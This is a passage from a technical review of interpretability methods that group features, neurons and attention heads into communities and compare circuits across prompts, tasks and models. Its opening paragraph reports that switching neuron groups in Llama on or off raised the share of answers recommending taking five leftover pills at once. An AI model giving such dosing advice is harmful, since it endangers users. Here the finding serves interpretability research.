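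In a more practical test, the developers analysed a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Without intervention, 28% of responses were harmful. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activations of a group of 23 that respond to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. These were the most striking results from 20 groups. Switching off another group reduced harmful answers to zero, but that group seems to handle following instructions in general, so a large effect doesn't guarantee that a group is specific to the behaviour.

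*ADAG* forms groups by applying spectral clustering, a network method, to a network of similarities. The pipeline also calculates the edges between neurons, but it uses them to draw the finished graph, not to form the groups.

### Grouping by responses to test prompts

Probe prompting, which Birardi and Paulo introduced in 2025 and revised in 2026, uses neither the edges nor a clustering algorithm. A language model writes four or five short test prompts about the concepts in the original one, and the pipeline records where each feature is active on them. Fixed rules then give each feature one of four roles:

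- It detects one particular word.
- It represents a concept and is active on several related words.
- It represents a relationship and is active across much of the prompt.
- It promotes a word that is about to come, such as "say Austin".

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The rules label one feature "say capital" because, on the test prompts, it is active on "the" and "as" when they come just before the word "capital". On the Dallas prompt it is most active on "is", so it could be mistaken for a detector of that word.

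The main test is the entity swap, the kind of intervention that made the model answer "Austin" to questions about other states. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a conference abstract by Birardi and Paulo, reports 45,596 interventions, while their June 2026 manuscript reports 44,596. The table shows how often the model's continuation contained the start of the intended new answer. Random controls had the same number of features in each layer as the group being tested, and influence controls used the most influential features up to that group's total influence.

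| Questions about | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups at several strengths and kept the best. For the random control, they kept the best of three sets, also at several strengths. The labelled groups had more chances, but that can hardly explain the difference between 72.8% and 0.7%.

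In three of the four areas, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, without steering the model to any particular new answer. Suppressing an answer is easy, so ablations alone are weak evidence that a group has the right label. Entity swaps are a stricter test because the model has to produce a specific new answer.

The swaps show that the labelled features carry the right concepts, but they do not show that the boundaries between groups are in the right places. The random features came from outside all the relevant groups, and Birardi and Paulo did not compare their groups with those from any other clustering method. They refined the rules' thresholds on pilot graphs and did not measure how much the results depend on them. All the questions require two steps of factual recall, and all were tested on one small model.

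### Grouping from descriptions alone

Patel and colleagues use even less information. Their pipeline gives a language model short descriptions of the 50 most influential features and prompts it to form named groups. The model then assigns the remaining features in batches of 50 and finally reviews all the groups, merging, renaming or dropping some. It is not given the features' edges, layers or token positions.

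This was enough for the pipeline to succeed on 97 of 100 questions about capitals. In two of the three failures, the graph had features for the intermediate step, but the pipeline left them out of its groups. In the third, the pruned graph had no such features.

Patel and colleagues also tested whether another language model could use a group's description to pick out which of ten features belonged to the group. It was right 67% of the time for hand-made groups, 93% for the full pipeline and 22% for random groups. These results probably overstate the pipeline's advantage over people, because the nine wrong choices came from features that the method had left ungrouped. People label only a few features, so many relevant ones remain ungrouped. When the pipeline also grouped only part of the graph, it scored about 81 to 83%.

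This approach fails on arithmetic. On about 200 addition problems, the pipeline produced 1,885 supernodes, but only 12 were named for an arithmetic mechanism. About 65% were named for tokens in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% were about producing some number. Yet the groups scored 87% on the same ten-feature test, so a group can be coherent and easy to recognise without helping to explain how the model gets its answer.

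### What the edges add

All three methods can group features without using the edges between them, and they work well on simple factual questions. No published study appears to have compared them with communities detected from the edges, for example by running the same entity swaps on both. So there is no evidence yet that edge-based communities make better supernodes, and there is some reason to expect worse ones, because modularity penalises groups whose members don't connect to each other.

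The edges seem more useful for telling similar features apart. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled features for addition from example texts alone, they mistook a feature that detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5. The two look alike in text because a 5 follows in both cases. Their connections differ because features for saying a number ending in 5 receive input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. Claude also ranked the "green" features better after it saw their downstream connections. A pipeline that groups features by description could check its groups by testing whether features in the same group have similar inputs and outputs.

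Edges between groups are derived from the edges between their features, and merging can create cycles that the original graph didn't have. Suppose a "Texas" group has features in layers 8 and 14 and a "say a capital" group has one in layer 11. If the layer 8 feature feeds the layer 11 feature, which feeds the layer 14 feature, the merged graph has edges in both directions between the two groups. Analysts should therefore calculate influence before merging and use a different null model for counting loops afterwards.

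Communities might be most useful for finding separate routes to an answer, which descriptions of individual features can't show. Ameisen and colleagues confirmed such routes with interventions. When 18L completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the answer but a smaller one on the other group. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along several routes, one of which works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the estimates mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, with the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. People found these routes by reading the graphs,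 and it would be fairly easy to check whether Louvain or Leiden finds them too.

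## Networks of the whole model

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so a route or community in it may not appear in the graph for another prompt. To describe the whole model, researchers define edges in other ways, and the definition determines what a community means. Edges based on weights show which parts of the model could affect each other. Edges based on activity show which parts vary together over many prompts. Edges based on attributions pooled across prompts show which parts tend to contribute to the same predictions.

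### Transcoder weights and interference

In an attribution graph, an edge's weight is the source's activation times a virtual weight. For two features on the same token, the part of the virtual weight that comes from the direct path through the residual stream is the same on every prompt, apart from normalisation. Ameisen and colleagues therefore considered reading a global graph directly from these weights. The main obstacle was interference. Feature directions overlap, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together.

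Suppose a transcoder has 10 million features and the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. If the feature directions were random, the cosine between two of them would have a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. Among the 50 trillion pairs, about 90,000 would be more than six standard deviations from zero by chance. A feature for Python code could have a strong edge to a "say Austin" feature, but the edge would never matter because no ordinary text activates both.

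Ameisen and colleagues reduced interference by adjusting each weight for how often the two features are active together:

$$w'_{s \to t} = w_{s \to t}\, \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_s z_t]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}$$

The averages run over a large sample of tokens. If the virtual weight from "Texas" to "say Austin" is 0.5, and "Texas" has an average activation of 4 when "say Austin" is active, the adjusted weight is about 2. The Python feature's edge falls to zero.

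The adjusted weights depend on the text sample as well as the model. They also miss strong suppression, because a feature is never active alongside one that it always switches off. They cover only effects within one token position, since effects between positions depend on each prompt's attention patterns.

### A map of what could communicate

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, from August 2026, Richard Zhe Wang avoided transcoders and used the model's own parts as nodes: attention heads, neurons, and the embedding and unembedding matrices. The map covers seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Each edge runs from a part that writes to the residual stream, with matrix $W$, to a later part that reads from it, with matrix $R$. Its strength is the coupling coefficient

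$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\, \|W\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ ranges from 0 to 1. Its square is a weighted average of squared cosines between the directions that $W$ writes and the directions that $R$ reads, with more weight on the directions that each matrix amplifies most.

The coefficient has an exact chance level. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the squared cosines between a unit vector and $d$ perpendicular axes sum to 1. If the vector points in a random direction, no axis is favoured, so each squared cosine averages $1/d$. $C^2$ is a weighted average of such squared cosines, so it also averages $1/d$, whatever the weights. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so its chance level is $C^2 \approx 0.0013$.

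One head can affect a later head's queries or keys, which set where that head attends, or its values, which set what it copies. Wang scored these three channels separately. On average across the channels, 70 to 89% of head pairs in each trained model scored more than two standard deviations from chance. In randomly initialised models, only 2 to 3% scored that far above chance and 2 to 3% that far below. Many pairs in the trained models scored below chance, meaning that the earlier head writes in directions the later head mostly does not read. In the value channel of GPT-2 small, 65% of pairs scored below chance and 25% above.

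This null model rotates one head's directions at random, so rejecting it shows only that training has aligned the heads in some way. Nearly half of all pairs in GPT-2 small were above chance, so the test can't identify the important edges. To select edges, Wang used a stricter baseline that compares each pair with the typical trained pair in the same channel and the same number of layers apart. This kept 1,051 of 28,512 candidates, of which at most 5% are expected to be false discoveries. Comparing pairs the same number of layers apart also prevents a general tendency towards long or short connections from producing edges.

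Each of the five Louvain communities in the resulting graph spanned at least eight of the model's twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's strongest induction heads, although the graph uses no information about behaviour.

### Removing a community of heads

To test whether this community carries out induction, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Random tokens are unpredictable the first time, so any improvement on the second block must come from copying. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their average values removed 94.7% of this improvement. Doing the same to five random sets of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the community, removed a median of 1.9%.

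That comparison slightly overstates the community's importance, because the five induction heads alone account for 60.8% of the improvement. A more informative test removed only the other 25 heads, which reduced the improvement by 72.9%, compared with a median of 2.8% for matched random sets. One of these 25 was already known to help induction heads by attending to the previous token. Removing that head alone reduced the improvement by 1.9%, and removing only the other 24 reduced it by 13.5%. The heads evidently compensate for one another, so testing one head at a time would miss most of their importance.

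The result was less clear in some of the five other models. The table shows how much of the improvement disappeared when Wang removed different sets of heads.

| Model | Heads in community | Whole community | Without its top induction heads | Random, same layers | Random, any layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 75.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 102.0% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
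| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 100.5% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 92.1% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 96.9% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

Values above 100% mean that the model predicted the second block worse than the first. The GPT-Neo result is uninformative because removing random heads did nearly as much damage. In Pythia-2.8B, the community was so large that half of the layer-matched control heads came from the community itself, so the last column is the better comparison. Removing the community also raised the loss on ordinary text, by 4.8 nats in GPT-2-large but only 0.51 nats in GPT-2 small. A rise of 0.7 nats roughly halves the probability that a model gives to the right token.

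Wang tested only this community because its function was already known. The other four communities in GPT-2 small have no established role. Wang also did not compare the graph's modularity with that of randomised graphs, so the ablation is much better evidence for the one community than the modularity score is for all five.

The map shows potential communication, which may not occur on a given prompt. There is some evidence that strong connections between neurons are used. GPT-2 small has 2,066 pairs of neurons in which the direction one neuron writes and the direction the other reads have a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value. On ordinary text, the activations of these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. A version of the map with transcoder features is possible in principle, but Wang leaves it to future work. It would also need to deal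 with interference.

### Neurons that contribute to the same predictions

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, from November 2026, pools attributions instead. Igor Shilov and colleagues, mostly at Goodfire, ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron at the last token by

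$$a = \left| h\, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right|$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $\hat{y}$ is the most likely next token. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.

Two neurons received an edge if they appeared together on this list for at least five prompts, and did so much more often than their individual frequencies would predict (a z-score of at least 8). This test works like a null model that preserves how often each neuron appears. Shilov and colleagues then ran the Leiden algorithm at six resolutions. They replaced modularity with a score that compares the weight inside a group with a fixed threshold, which avoids the resolution limit. They also excluded 17 neurons that appeared on the list for more than a fifth of prompts, because these would have been hubs everywhere.

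The researchers tested the communities on another 10 million prompts. A community passed on a given prompt, within some set of its layers, if three conditions held:

- Switching off its neurons in those layers changed the prediction substantially.
- Keeping its neurons, but switching off all other MLP neurons in those layers except the 17 common ones, left the prediction almost unchanged.
- Switching off the community as well as those other neurons changed the prediction substantially, which confirmed that the layers mattered.

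For example, six neurons in six layers help the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential", but without these neurons it predicts "crucial". On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the original prediction. Keeping only these six and four of the common neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave 0.053.

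Removing any one of the community's six neurons made almost no difference, even though the strongest could perform much of the community's function alone. Other communities depend on a single neuron. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Community membership therefore doesn't show how much a neuron matters by itself.

At least one community passed for 10.3% of the new prompts. For 3.3% of prompts, a single community accounted for at least twelve layers. Shilov and colleagues estimated what chance would produce by shuffling neurons between communities, keeping each neuron in its layer and each community the same size. In a smaller run with 1 million prompts, the shuffled communities passed for 2.9% of prompts and the real ones for 9.9%. Chance therefore explains some of the coverage, but well under half.

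In the same run, the researchers also chose the top neurons by activation instead of attribution. The resulting communities covered only 2.5 to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled ones. By this test, neurons that are strongly active together form much poorer groups than neurons that affect the prediction together, which is a reason for caution about any network built only from co-activation.

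Most of the communities handle small, local choices. A language model labelled 42% of those found at one resolution as completing common phrases, such as "each other", 20% as suppressing particular words, and only 4% as involving retrieval or computation. The method analyses only the last token, so it can't find groups that gather information at earlier positions, such as the step from "Dallas" to "Texas". The tests for one layer, even when passed, explain only that layer's part in the prediction.

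### Small-world networks of attention heads

A network is small-world if a node's neighbours tend to be connected to each other and short paths join distant nodes. Some studies of brains have linked this property to higher intelligence. *Looking Inside LLMs* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether there is a similar link in language models.

For a node $i$ with $k_i$ neighbours, the clustering coefficient is the share of possible edges among those neighbours that exist:

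$$C_i = \frac{2e_i}{k_i(k_i-1)}$$

where $e_i$ is the number of edges among them. Global efficiency $E$ is the average of one divided by the shortest distance between each pair of nodes. The small-world index compares the average clustering $C$ and the efficiency with those of randomised graphs that keep every node's degree:

$$\mathrm{SWI} = \frac{C}{C_{rand}} \times \frac{E}{E_{rand}}$$

Ignoring weights and directions, the seven-edge Dallas graph has an index of 0.95, about what its degrees alone would produce.

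Huang and colleagues used attention heads as nodes. They ran each model on 400 abstract reasoning questions and measured how similarly the query vectors of each pair of heads varied across questions. They connected the most similar 25% of pairs with edges. They then compared the index with the model's loss on the answers to other questions from the same benchmark.

Across six Qwen and Llama models, a higher index always went with a lower loss. On the easier questions, the index rose from 0.92 for Llama 3.2 1B to 1.82 for Qwen3 14B. Model size could explain this result, because the models follow the same order by size (1, 3, 4, 8, 8 and 14 billion parameters). The index also rose as the loss fell across seven checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, which are all the same size. But any measure that increases steadily during training would show the same correlation. A more convincing test would compare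 models of equal size and training that differ in reasoning ability.

These networks are also probably not all small-world. An index of 1 means no more clustering and efficiency than the random graphs, and most of the Pythia checkpoints were below that. The efficiency term probably adds little, because when a quarter of all pairs are connected, almost any two heads in a random graph of several hundred are within two steps of each other. Linking heads by similarity also produces clustering automatically, because if head A varies like B, and B varies like C, then A will usually vary somewhat like C. Randomly rewiring the edges destroys this tendency, so the null model is too weak to show that training organised the heads in a special way.

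Huang and colleagues then divided the heads of Llama 3.2 3B into Louvain communities and compared the most important quarter of the heads, judged by gradients, with the rest. Their bridge score is the participation coefficient, which is low if a head's connections stay within few communities. Of the important heads, 89% had a bridge score at or below the median, compared with 37% of the others. Important heads were also more likely to have an above-median share of their connections inside their own community (49% compared with 24%). But these two percentages imply that only about 30% of all heads were above the median, and about half should be, so the second result needs checking.

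The main intervention was pruning, or setting a share of the model's weights to zero. The researchers removed fewer weights from heads with low bridge scores and strong connections within their community, and from layers with many such heads. The table shows the perplexity of Qwen3 8B on Wikipedia text after two standard methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, removed 70% of its weights. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

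| How the pruning was distributed | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 71.10 | 30.05 |
| By the best competing method | 57.31 | 25.13 |
| By layer and head scores | 52.56 | 20.10 |
| By layer scores only | 58.29 | 30.31 |
| By head scores only | 97.55 | 40.07 |

The full method works well and had the lowest perplexity in the other models too. But the head scores alone did worse than uniform pruning, which is surprising if they identify the heads that matter. The layer scores alone helped with Wanda but not with SparseGPT. The layer scores also determine how much to remove from each layer's MLP, which isn't part of the network. A useful control would shuffle the scores among heads or layers and prune again. Without one, the method's success is only indirect evidence that small-world structure supports reasoning.

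### Skills, synergy and redundancy

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) connects parts of a language model according to the skills they support. Bhandari, Chen and Gao asked ChatGPT 3.5 which cognitive skills the questions in 174 multiple-choice datasets required. They then pruned Llama 2 and two related models separately for each dataset and recorded how much of each weight matrix remained. They drew a strong edge between two matrices if these mattered for datasets that required similar skills.

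The resulting communities of matrices had different mixes of skills. But when the researchers grouped the skills into communities, the groups did not match established categories such as memory, language and social cognition. To test the matrix communities, they fine-tuned only the matrices in the relevant one. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning random sets of the same size, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy, and fine-tuning the whole model worked best. This test therefore did not support the idea that each community is a specialised unit.

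Another approach measures how much information pairs of heads carry about their future activity. Information is redundant if each head provides it separately, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) builds one network with synergy as the edge weight and another with redundancy. In every model examined, the synergy network had higher global efficiency and the redundancy network had higher modularity. The paper draws a parallel with the human brain, where other researchers had found the same contrast. Redundancy is close to similarity, though, so a redundancy network should form clusters for the same reason a similarity network does.

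There is better evidence that the synergy score identifies important heads. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), highly synergistic heads are absent from randomly initialised models, and ablating these heads harms performance on complex tasks more than ablating redundant ones. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ranked the heads of Gemma 3 12B by synergy minus redundancy, then gradually removed them and measured accuracy on school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell fastest when they started with the most synergistic heads, more slowly with random heads, and slowest with the most redundant ones.

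These experiments support the ranking of individual heads. They don't test the modularity or efficiency of either network, because they didn't change how the heads were grouped or connected. Zhang and colleagues reduced each head's output for each token to a single number, its length, and calculated the scores from only ten questions.

### How the networks change during training

Training checkpoints can show when a pattern appears. In the communication map, heads begin to align very early. After 1,000 training steps, 61 to 84% of head pairs in two Pythia models were already aligned above chance in the query and key channels, and none were below chance. Pairs below chance became common later, rising from 7% at step 1,000 to 63% at the end of training in the value channel of Pythia-160m. The same measure stays at chance in untrained models, so these changes reflect learning, but Wang doesn't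 connect them to the appearance of particular abilities.

Rocchetti (2025), in *Modeling Transformers as complex networks to analyze learning dynamics*, followed the six-layer model Pythia-14M through 143 training checkpoints. An edge joined two components if zeroing the first component's output changed the direction of the second's output by more than a chosen threshold. The numbers of nodes and edges grew quickly over the first 20,000 steps, as the model got better at completing "The Durs" with "ley" in a passage about the Dursleys. Both numbers then began to fall. Rocchetti interprets this as exploration followed by consolidation.

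The components with the most outgoing influence, which included the embedding and the first MLP, were stable after about 10,000 steps, while those with the most incoming influence kept changing. Position alone would produce roughly the first result, and the study had no null model to rule this out. It also used only one prompt, so its graphs are closer to a series of component graphs than to a network of the whole model. The ablations confirm the individual edges, but no experiment tested the proposed phases or hubs.

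### Where communities have causal support

The causal evidence is strongest for the group of heads responsible for copying, most clearly in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and for the neuron communities in Llama 3.1 8B, which passed their tests on about a tenth of prompts, mostly for local word choices. In both cases, researchers removed a whole group and compared the damage with that from removing comparable random groups. Pruning supports the small-world communities only indirectly, the skill communities failed their main practical test, and the evidence for communities in the redundancy network is still only descriptive.

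Even the successful tests confirm only groups of nodes and provide little evidence about the edges inside them. The copying heads might work in sequence, or several might do the same job in parallel, and removing all of them doesn't show which. For the "an" neurons, the ablations suggest mostly parallel contributions. The directed edges in attribution graphs could help settle this, but none of these studies used transcoder features as nodes. The neuron method would be fairly easy to adapt. Researchers could connect features that have high influence on the same prompts, find communities, and test them on new prompts with the same shuffled control.

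## Comparing graphs across prompts, tasks and models

Pooling many prompts into one network shows which parts of a model work together but hides differences between prompts or tasks. To study those differences, researchers have to compare separate graphs. They can match nodes by identity and count how many the graphs share. This works only within one model and one set of nodes, because feature 4,127 of one transcoder is unrelated to feature 4,127 of another. They can also compare graphs without matching nodes by using fingerprints, which are lists of network statistics, such as motif scores, that can be calculated for any graph.

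Overlap and fingerprints can give opposite answers, because overlap shows whether a model reuses the same parts, while a fingerprint shows whether it arranges different parts in the same way. Suppose a model names the capital of the state containing Oakland by the same steps that it uses for Dallas. The Oakland graph then has "Oakland", "California", "say Sacramento" and the output "Sacramento" in place of "Dallas", "Texas", "say Austin" and the output "Austin". Only "capital" and "say a capital" appear in both graphs, so the graphs share two of their ten distinct nodes and one of their 13 distinct edges. But the nodes are connected in the same way, so fingerprints that ignore the edge weights match exactly.

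### Measures of overlap

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of nodes or edges in both graphs by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical graphs score 1 and graphs with nothing in common score 0. Scores in between can look surprisingly low. For example, two 100-node circuits that share 80 nodes score 80/120, or 0.67. Two random circuits that each contain a share $p$ of the model's units score about $p/(2-p)$, or 0.05 if each covers 10% of the model.

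Circuit size also limits the index. If one circuit has four times as many edges as another, their index can't exceed 0.25, even if the larger circuit contains every edge of the smaller one. Recall, the share of one circuit's edges that another contains, avoids this limit but favours large circuits, which are more likely to contain any given edge.

Both measures treat the strongest edge in a graph and the weakest one alike. Cosine similarity takes account of the scores:

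$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\sum_e a_e b_e}{\sqrt{\sum_e a_e^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_e b_e^2}}$$

Here $a_e$ and $b_e$ are the scores of edge $e$ in the two graphs, or zero if the edge is absent. If the Oakland graph had the same weights as the Dallas graph in the worked example, their similarity would be 9/81, or 0.11, because the only edge they share has a weight of 3. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tried this measure in pilot experiments with gradient-based scores and got very similar values for all circuits. They think this is because gradient-based methods are better at ranking edges than at estimating the size of each edge's effect.

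### How much circuits vary by chance

An overlap of 0.5 between the circuits for two tasks means little unless we know how much two circuits for the same task overlap. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for component graphs of GPT-2 small and two small Llama models on three standard tasks. In GPT-2 small, they calculated each edge's exact effect on single prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, so an edge's importance varies a lot even without estimation error. With a gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

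Méloux and colleagues then repeated circuit discovery on slightly different data. When they resampled the original prompts with replacement 100 times, the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.561. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. The index was 0.790 for circuits from newly generated datasets and 0.799 for those from paraphrased prompts. Resampling with replacement repeats some prompts and omits about 37% of them, which may partly explain the lower value. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it scores above 0.8 on the resampling test, which is higher than the average for their own circuits.

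Changing the method had a larger effect. In one Llama model, different ways of combining scores across prompts and replacing activations gave two circuits with a Jaccard index of only 0.086. But one circuit had 10 edges and the other 28, so the index could not have exceeded 0.36. Some of the circuits also explained the model poorly. Those for indirect object identification had 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. Part of the instability may therefore come from circuits that were too small to capture the behaviour.

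Better estimates can reduce some of the variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, improved on EAP-IG, which multiplies an average gradient by the total change in an activation. Their method, CEAP, divides the path between the two contrasting prompts into $K$ steps and multiplies each gradient $g_k$ by the change in the activation $a$ during that step:

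$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\left(a^{k+1}-a^k\right)$$

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and stays at 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. CEAP gives the true effect, 2, but EAP-IG gives 1 because it averages the gradients of both steps, including the one in which the activation didn't change. Wu and colleagues used both methods to find circuits from separate samples of 1,000 prompts in four models. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples about as much as EAP-IG's, or more.

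CEAP did not remove the effect of wording. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, circuits for single prompts fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. This seems to conflict with the score of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The discrepancy probably arises because Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, which hides differences between individual prompts.

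Wu and colleagues also tested whether circuits for different templates merge in models trained to have very few nonzero weights. As the weights became sparser, overlap between templates rose, but overlap between different tasks rose by a similar amount. The template results alone would have suggested that the model was learning a more general method.

Attribution graphs have no sampling noise of this kind, because tracing the same prompt with the same transcoder and settings repeats the same calculation. But each graph covers only one prompt, so the wording matters more. If every arithmetic prompt in a study has the form "36+59=" and every factual prompt is a full sentence, the graphs may differ because of the prompt format rather than the task. Retraining the transcoder also adds variation, since many features do not reappear.

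### Consistency and specificity

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of tasks. It covers addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard school science questions. The models were two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani scored the model's units with EAP-IG and with RelP, the method with a simplified backward pass, and kept the top 10% in the main analysis. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as units, and once with individual MLP neurons.

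A task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of its single-prompt circuits. Reuse measures consistency within the task, as the average share of a single-prompt circuit $C_i$ that belongs to the task circuit $S$:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To test whether the circuit matters, Li and Subramani set its units to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. They compared this with zeroing a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number and mix of units. The difference in accuracy, divided by the model's normal accuracy, is the circuit's necessity. Finally, the specificity gap compares the damage to task $A$ from removing its own circuit with the average damage from removing the circuits of the other five tasks:

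$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

where $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$, in percentage points, after removing the circuit for task $B$.

| Units and method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
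| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The same heads and MLP blocks recur in component circuits from prompt to prompt, but these circuits are not specific to their tasks. Removing the addition circuit harms other tasks about as much as removing their own circuits does. Neuron circuits are fairly specific, but few of their neurons recur across prompts. Even 3.9% recurrence is more than chance would produce, because if each prompt's circuit were a random 10% of the model, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero led to the same conclusions.

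The result for EAP-IG component circuits is less surprising than it looks, because a typical single-prompt circuit contains 20 to 24 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 MLP blocks and almost nothing else. Switching off nearly all of a model's MLP blocks will ruin most tasks, whichever task the circuit came from. There are also too few MLP blocks outside the circuit for a properly matched random control, so necessity is hard to interpret. RelP's component circuits contain more attention heads, but removing these circuits did little more damage than removing random controls, so they may not capture much of each task.

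Li and Subramani also removed components that appeared in every prompt's circuit for one task but not in every prompt's circuit for another. This mainly affected the task itself only for addition, where it eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

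Circuits differed more between methods than between tasks. Component circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. A comparison that used EAP-IG for one task and RelP for another would therefore mostly measure the difference between the two methods.

For Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with sparse autoencoder features, which are the closest of these units to the nodes of an attribution graph. Feature circuits were smaller than neuron circuits, with an average of 226 units compared with 2,242, but they didn't solve the problem of consistency. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and over 90% for components. A dictionary four times as large did not raise reuse on the three tasks they checked. The specificity gap was 28.3% of normal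 accuracy, almost the same as for neurons despite the smaller circuits.

In indirect object identification, the model has to choose the right name. Removing the 256 features common to at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while those that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. An overlap score would therefore count the template features and miss the ones that select the name.

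### Grammar and reasoning

In people, brain regions that respond to language are largely separate from those for reasoning and mathematics. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle tested whether language models have a similar division between formal tasks, which concern the form of language, and functional tasks, which use language to do something else. The formal tasks include subject–verb agreement and pluralizing invented words ("one trult", "two trults"), and the functional tasks include tracking which object is in which box and naming a country's capital. For each of ten tasks in each of five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they found the smallest EAP-IG circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

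Circuit overlap gives little sign of a separate network for formal language. If there were one, circuits for formal tasks would overlap strongly with each other and weakly with the rest, but the median Jaccard index for edges was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between one of each. Closely related tasks scored higher, for example 0.43 for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, so overlap does identify near-identical tasks.

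Nearly all of these overlaps were significantly larger than expected for random sets of edges, but random sets are a weak null model. Every circuit in the study contained every MLP block, and most edges common to all the circuits joined one MLP block to another. The expected overlap would be higher under a null model that kept the mix of edge types. Removing the common edges cut the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

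A functional comparison gave a clearer division. Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit for one task performs another:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_{\varnothing}}{m - m_{\varnothing}}$$

Here $m$ is the full model's score on the second task, $m_C$ is its score when only the first task's circuit works normally, and $m_{\varnothing}$ is its score when no part of it does. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the two kinds, depending on which kind of task the circuit came from. When Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by these scores, all five formal tasks grouped together. The same happened with circuits made of whole components or single neurons.

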